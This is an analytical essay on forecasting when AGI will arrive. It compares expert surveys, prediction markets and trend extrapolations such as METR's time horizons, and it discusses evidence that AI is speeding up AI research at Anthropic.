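Suppose five researchers give AGI a 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 80% chance of arriving by 2040. The mean is about 18% and the median is 2%. Their answers for 2150 might be 5%, 95%, 99%, 100% and 100%, with a mean of 80% and a median of 99%. One high estimate raises the mean for 2040 and one low estimate reduces it for 2150, so a curve of means rises over a longer period than a curve of medians. The reanalysis shows the same pattern on a larger scale.

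| Question and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled curve reaches 80% before either of the others, even though it includes all the answers about occupations. The mean for FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because a sizeable minority of respondents gave it a low probability even by 2500, though most thought it nearly certain by then. For 2080 and 2100, the answers about FAOL cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few near 50%.

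Adamczewski is moderately confident that pooling the two questions is an improvement, because they are about nearly the same event. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and says he chose it for convenience. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For answers of 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, while the ordinary mean gives 5.5%. If the first answer drops to 0.1%, the geometric method gives 1.0%, but the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%. A forecaster may have a good reason for answering 0.1% rather than 1%, and the ordinary mean almost ignores the difference. However, many researchers answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the geometric result to 0% or 100% as well.

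No method of merging the forecasts removes the disagreement. For automation by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter above 60%. Researchers did not seem to realise how far apart they were. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Adamczewski adds that part of the spread comes from the questions. The same people might have given very different answers to another version, which would mean they had no settled opinion.

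### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

If a survey asks different people each time, its results can change just because the respondents did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) reduces this problem by surveying a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters have lately underestimated AI more than the experts have.

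The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
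- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is easier to meet than HLMI, which includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A footnote in the same article describes this easier standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks, which would be harder than beating the 90th percentile.

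The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it happened at all. It did not ask directly when AGI would exist. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050. Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including that chance means multiplying each year's probability by 0.8.

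| By the end of | Chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

By the panel's estimates, the overall chance that AGI has arrived passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises evenly. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people. Still, a date in the late 2050s is better than 2050 for comparing the panel with a forecaster whose median already allows for AGI never arriving.

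Agreement could also come well after AGI. To be sure that a system met the definition, a panelist would need to know how it performed in every desk job, from tax law to air-traffic planning. If the panel took three years to become convinced, its date for AGI's arrival would be three years earlier than its date for agreement. The panel could instead agree too soon if a system impressed most members before anyone had tried it in the harder occupations.

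In the same wave, respondents forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Experts therefore expected about twenty years to pass between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and a panel agreeing that AGI exists. They presumably think that AGI needs much more than skill at programming, or that progress will slow. AI was already progressing faster than some of their forecasts, since a model tested during the survey nearly reached the time horizon that the median expert had forecast for the end of the year.

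A standing panel lets researchers see individuals change their minds. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that places credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Both rounds came before the summer's break-in at Hugging Face and the autumn's mathematical results.

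An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute about how its results were reported. The panel had considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes every human software engineer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant that does not transform society. In its introduction to the panel, the institute said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025 a critic pointed out that respondents had instead been asked to estimate what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for events.

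For example, one expert might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that none will. Another might be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, although the second sees no chance of rapid progress. The question about AGI has a related weakness because it also depends on what colleagues will say, but a forecast of whether a majority will agree is at least a probability.

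The critic also recalled how strongly wording had affected one of the institute's surveys in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered with a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in" some number. People rarely think about such probabilities, and a blank followed by a percent sign may have led them to write a small whole number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticized how the 2023 survey of AI researchers framed its question about extinction, to which half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Both examples concern extinction, but people are just as unused to estimating a date for AGI.

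### Metaculus

On Metaculus, volunteers can change their forecasts whenever they like, so its combined forecast responds to news faster than any survey. Its main AGI question requires a single system to do all of the following:

- pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people who are trying to catch it out, and who can send it text, images and audio;
- put together a detailed model car from its instructions, using a robot body;
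- score at least 75% in every subject of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems at the first attempt.

The two written tests are now easy for leading models. The date depends mainly on when AI can assemble the model car and pass the conversation test, and on how soon someone puts all four abilities into one system. A company with a superhuman AI researcher might see no reason to teach it to assemble a model car. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which replaces the robotic assembly task with an old video game and has easier tests of language and mathematics.

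In 2020 the main Metaculus forecast put AGI about fifty years away. By early 2025 it was about five years away, according to 80,000 Hours, a far larger change than surveys of researchers recorded over a similar period. By February 2026 the forecast had lengthened again to about seven years, with 80,000 Hours reporting a date of 2033. Metaculus rewards accurate forecasters with points and a public record, but this question's conditions have not yet been met, so nobody has earned a reputation by getting it right.

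### Who answers

Who is polled can matter as much as how the questions are worded. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of extinction risks, asked attendees when they expected AGI. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The latest was 2045, two years earlier than the date for HLMI from the large 2023 survey.

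The definition closely resembles full automation of labor (FAOL), for which researchers in 2023 gave a date of 2116. Readers disagreed about why the two dates are 83 years apart. One thought the gap came mainly from replacing "all" jobs with 90% of them, since respondents no longer had to consider the hardest occupation to automate. Another thought the two surveys had asked very different people.

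The LEAP panel answered only about two months after the summit's attendees, so new developments explain little of the difference between their forecasts. LEAP's definition was more lenient in some ways, since it set a 90% standard for tasks and left out physical work. Several people at the summit said that physical jobs had made their dates later, in one case by one to three years. Yet the panel's experts gave 2050, or the late 2050s after allowing for the chance that AGI never arrives. LEAP also required success in every desk occupation and agreement among the panelists, which would add some time, but much of the remaining gap of about two decades probably comes from who was answering.

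People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make AI safety their career. Suppose that 20% of researchers expect AGI by 2035, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to become leaders in AI safety. Then 71% of those leaders would expect AGI by 2035 (200 / (200 + 80)). These numbers are invented, but the real figure at the summit was 73%. Selection alone could produce a majority this large, even if safety leaders knew no more than other researchers.

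They may still be right. Some may have entered the field because they studied the evidence carefully and found it convincing, in which case the selection favours better-informed people. Or they may have arrived with the belief and stayed among people who shared it. A poll of their conclusions cannot distinguish between these explanations. One attendee of such meetings complained that the organisers invite people partly because they agree, give them essays by others who agree, and then report that leaders in the field have reached a view. The organisers accepted that the group was selected but thought the complaint overstated the essays' influence.

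Selection affects broader surveys too. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Background can also make a large difference among people who do the same work. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Both groups had published at the same conferences, and nobody has shown that either knew something about AI that the other did not.

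### What a poll can show without a theory

The researchers in these surveys know how to build AI systems, but they do not know what general intelligence requires. They also disagree about what has driven progress over the past decade, so they are unlikely to agree about the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine that the decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. On average, respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most. But their answers varied widely, and suspiciously many said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress.

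A larger survey cannot solve this problem. When people estimate the weight of an ox at a fair, some guess too high and others too low, and most of the errors cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same products, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction. If each person's date has a typical error of σ years, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* dates has a typical error of

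σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If σ is 20 years and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of 1,714 answers will typically be wrong by about six months. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the average will typically be wrong by about 14 years. An average of only 100 answers would also be wrong by about 14 years, and adding the other 1,614 would reduce the error by less than a month. Nobody knows the true values of σ and ρ for AGI, but the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 suggests that ρ is well above zero, since thousands of people moved in the same direction within about a year.

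For this reason, the narrow margins of error on some survey charts are easy to misread. They show how precisely the survey measured average opinion. Grace and colleagues point out that the margin narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. A survey could measure the average opinion to within a few months even if that opinion were wrong by decades.

Polls are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of when AGI will arrive, which makes them useful for checking appeals to expert opinion. In October 2023, the combined forecast of ordinary AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Company leaders and safety campaigners were therefore not alone in taking early dates seriously, even before most of the advances that have since changed people's minds, but researchers as a whole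 did not expect AGI within a few years.

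## What follows from extending the trends

Trend extrapolation starts from measurements instead of opinions. A forecaster plots some measure of AI progress against time and extends the line to find when it would reach the level they count as AGI. The choice of level can change that date as much as any disagreement about the slope.

### Time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that a logistic regression fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, so each doubling of a task's length counts as an equal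 step. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The time the AI takes doesn't affect its horizon, though agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The result depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or two hours. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so the 99% horizon is just under five minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, nearly all of them very short.

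A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may have a much higher or lower chance of success on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who already knew the code might finish a two-hour task much faster.

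*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace has since increased. The middle two rows below come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

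| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, measured in 2025 | 7 months (about 210 days) | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest figure, November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been devoting a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that improves coding and mathematics. Once that share is large, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the company's total. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

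### Running out of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon only if it has tasks that the model fails. The version of its test that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The human completion times for many of the longest tasks were also estimates, because METR had not timed anyone doing them.

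In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. On the new set, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

Other tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored so close to perfect that its estimated time horizon ranges from eight minutes to an hour.

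The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference in speed between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The choice of tasks affects the horizons even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a separate set of machine-learning problems, put Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but found a doubling time of 4.8 months, well within the range in the table.

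Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability, though. William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

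### The Epoch Capabilities Index and computing power

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score, gets around the shortage of hard tasks by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. Epoch can therefore place a 2023 model and a 2026 model on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current ECI level at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. By 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart had reported in Epoch's newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. At 15 points a year, that 13-point rise would have taken about ten months, but it took three. Some of the difference may come from the calculation, since Epoch switched to a new statistical method during 2026, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

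A forecaster who says AI progress has sped up assumes that a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. In *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but a small rise in a test score might reflect a huge gain in ability or hardly any. If he is right, models can still be ranked, but extending a trend line is a problem because the line's shape depends on the scale.

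Some forecasters extrapolate the inputs to AI development instead of the performance of AI systems. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Another 2024 estimate was that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in effective compute of roughly 11 to 14 times a year.

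The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Training runs can outpace that only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the chips. Sarma and colleagues consider computing power one of the more trustworthy inputs to a forecast because it follows from the economics of hardware and from investors risking their own money.

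Effective compute is hard to measure. To say that a new algorithm is equivalent to three times as much computing power, a researcher has to decide when two models are equally capable, which requires a measure of capability such as the ECI. In August the AI Futures Project began showing the ECI by default on its website, partly because it had come to doubt that a single amount of training compute determines what a model can do.

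### Working an extrapolation

As of 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Suppose a forecaster defines the arrival of AGI as the point when the 80% horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. That is 111 times as long, or about 6.8 doublings. The horizon would reach that length in October 2028 if it doubled every 135 days, or in March 2030 if it doubled every 210 days.

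A forecaster who thinks AGI requires a different horizon gets a different date from the same line.

| 80% horizon taken to mean AGI | Doublings needed | At 135 days each | At 210 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 2.4 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 6.8 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | February 2030 | April 2032 |
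| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 13.7 | May 2031 | March 2034 |

Using the slower slope instead of the faster one delays the working-month date by 17 months. Keeping the faster slope but requiring a working year instead of a month delays the date by 16 months. METR can estimate the slope more precisely by testing more models, but those tests can't determine which row a forecaster should use.

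The starting point is already out of date. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. METR publishes a result whenever it finishes testing a model, so the jump does not mean that AI improved that much in 18 days. Starting from the new figure, the horizon would reach a working month earlier, in June 2028 if it doubles every 135 days and in August 2029 if it doubles every 210 days. At the latest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, it would get there in January 2028.

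When METR's tasks became too easy, some analysts began estimating horizons from ECI scores. One such estimate put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, when the 135-day line predicted three hours. If the estimate is right, the horizon doubled four times in the period when the line predicted one doubling.

The 50% horizon gives an even earlier date. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is measured at 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually are, a horizon of one working month is two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in the middle of 2027.

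All these dates assume a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has been getting shorter. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 135 days, an endless series of doublings takes 1,350 days in total (135 ÷ 0.1), and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2029. If each takes 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite in September 2033. An infinite horizon is conceivable, because an AI that could carry out any project a person could would have no maximum project length. METR found that steady doubling fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve like this, but the shorter doubling times since then make acceleration more plausible.

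### From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model

More elaborate forecasts model the causes of progress as well as its pace. They build on the biological anchors report, which Cotra wrote in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy. Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. A low anchor, based on one person's upbringing, was about 10²⁴ operations, which is what a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in thirty years. A high anchor, based on all the computation in the evolution of animal brains, was around 10⁴¹. Cotra spread probability across several anchors, projected when someone could afford each amount of computation, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

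In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, giving more attention to AI that speeds up research. Training also seemed likely to need less computation than the report had assumed. Around the same time, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly twenty times the computation of the low anchor and did not get AGI, so that anchor failed as a threshold.

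The AI Futures Model replaces biology with measurements of current AI. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is an easier standard than a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which must also choose experiments well. As of August 2026, the model works as follows:

1. The forecaster enters estimates of how fast the leading company's computing power and research staff will grow.
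2. The model adds the coding that AI does to the coding that people do, and uses the total, along with computing power and research taste, to calculate how fast algorithms improve.
3. Better algorithms raise effective compute after the company has trained a new model with them.
4. The new model does more of the coding, so the next improvement comes sooner.
5. When capability reaches a required level, the Automated Coder has arrived, and the same loop continues towards TED-AI.

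The computer runs this thousands of times, drawing different values from the forecaster's ranges, and the results form a distribution of dates.

The original model used METR's time horizon to set the level required in step 5. Lifland and colleagues came to see "huge weaknesses" in this. They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much the trend would accelerate, which could change the date enormously. In August they added two other ways to set the level, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue.

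They give the most weight to the speed-up. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

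The evidence for those inputs is weak. METR had measured speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's surveys of its employees, the answers rose from a typical 1.25 to an average of 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months, but the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling every 3.5 months. The simple calculation therefore produces very different dates depending on which figures the forecaster trusts.

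| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

A reader of the August update objected that a speed-up is the wrong thing to extrapolate, because a tool that makes programmers 20 times faster produces nothing without programmers. The reader wanted evidence of AI working alone. The full model assumes that AI will get there. Its share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, which Lifland and colleagues set to pass 100% eventually. If the curve levelled off at 99%, a company would always need a few people and the Automated Coder would never arrive.

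The revenue method assumes that the leading company's revenue rises by a constant factor for each ECI point. So far it has risen about tenfold for every 15 points. If a forecaster expected an Automated Coder to arrive when revenue reached 30 times today's level, tenfold annual growth would get there in 18 months. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow to between five and seven times a year, and at six times it would take 23 months. They point out that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, neither of which indicates much about coding ability.

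Each forecaster combined the three methods and adjusted the result by judgement. In August, they gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
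| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moved the forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Both had reason to be wary, because until August the model had left out the time a company needs to train a new system with better algorithms. It had also assumed that AI contributed nothing to current progress, which by then made the projected date too early.

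Kokotajlo was more confident than before because the three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three share the model's assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms will improve. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing them. The group moved its dates earlier again in November.

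### Whether the score amounts to AGI

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. Its tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a computer can check. It has found similar growth in other fields, but expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks are closer to a researcher's daily work than fixing a bug is, and a model with a week-long horizon on software still failed at them.

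Figures from inside the companies are lower too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, compared with a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) finds that 80% horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as those from real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those from real work at Google.

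A 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, the gap delays any given horizon by about 22 months at 135 days a doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that horizons on real work grow more slowly, which would make the delay keep getting longer. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, though four months at one company is a short record. Another difficulty, which Naam discusses, is that some real tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over have no solution, even a perfect AI could complete at most 80% of them, however short they were.

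Even a perfect measure of real work would not settle what horizon AGI requires. That depends on what makes long projects different from short ones. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do a project of any size, with some copies dividing up the work and others carrying it out. On the 135-day line, the 80% horizon reaches 80 hours in June 2028. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way would fully work, because people on a long project rely on a shared understanding that they never write down, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

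Someone who thinks AGI needs continual learning would expect long projects to differ in kind from short tasks. On that view, a system could complete every 80-hour task on METR's list and still fail at a three-year project. This person and Cotra could agree on every measurement and on the slope of the trend line, and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

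## Measuring acceleration inside an AI company

All of these extrapolations assume some pace of progress, and AI now does part of the work that determines it. If AI is speeding up AI research, every date in the tables moves earlier. The size of that speed-up is also the closest equivalent to the neutron counts in Chicago, because it should rise as a company gets closer to building a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

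### METR's findings at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no money for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

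The data included models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try these models itself but learned when each had become available to most employees. METR could therefore place them on the same timeline as the public models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) With the unreleased models included, a lasting change of pace looks more likely.

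Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |
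| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. But the 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis raised this problem about every scale of AI ability.

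METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise that followed, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more of them with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

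The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

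Readers cannot judge some important conclusions without the missing evidence. Even that evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

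### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She is employed by METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms must supply all of the acceleration in effective compute. If each had contributed half of past progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough, because 5 + 1 is twice 2 + 1. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.
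2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays on its old trend, doubling the rate takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Hiring and growing computing power used to make up for this. At twice the pace, ideas become harder to find twice as fast, but the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. AI's contribution must therefore keep rising just to hold the new pace, and after several months Cotra thinks it may need to be around 10 times.

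A tenfold speed-up in this sense helps far more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination. Cotra compares the speed-up to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside. She says the figure is very uncertain and could be much higher or lower.

The form of the second step matters a lot. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a similar model that gives labour slightly more weight, with software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In his model, tripling the rate of discovery takes about 7 times the labour instead of 9.

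### Whether researchers are ten times faster

Cotra's figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees reported in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average in October was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The number is hard to believe if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. That claim implies that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings. Greenblatt thought that very unlikely.

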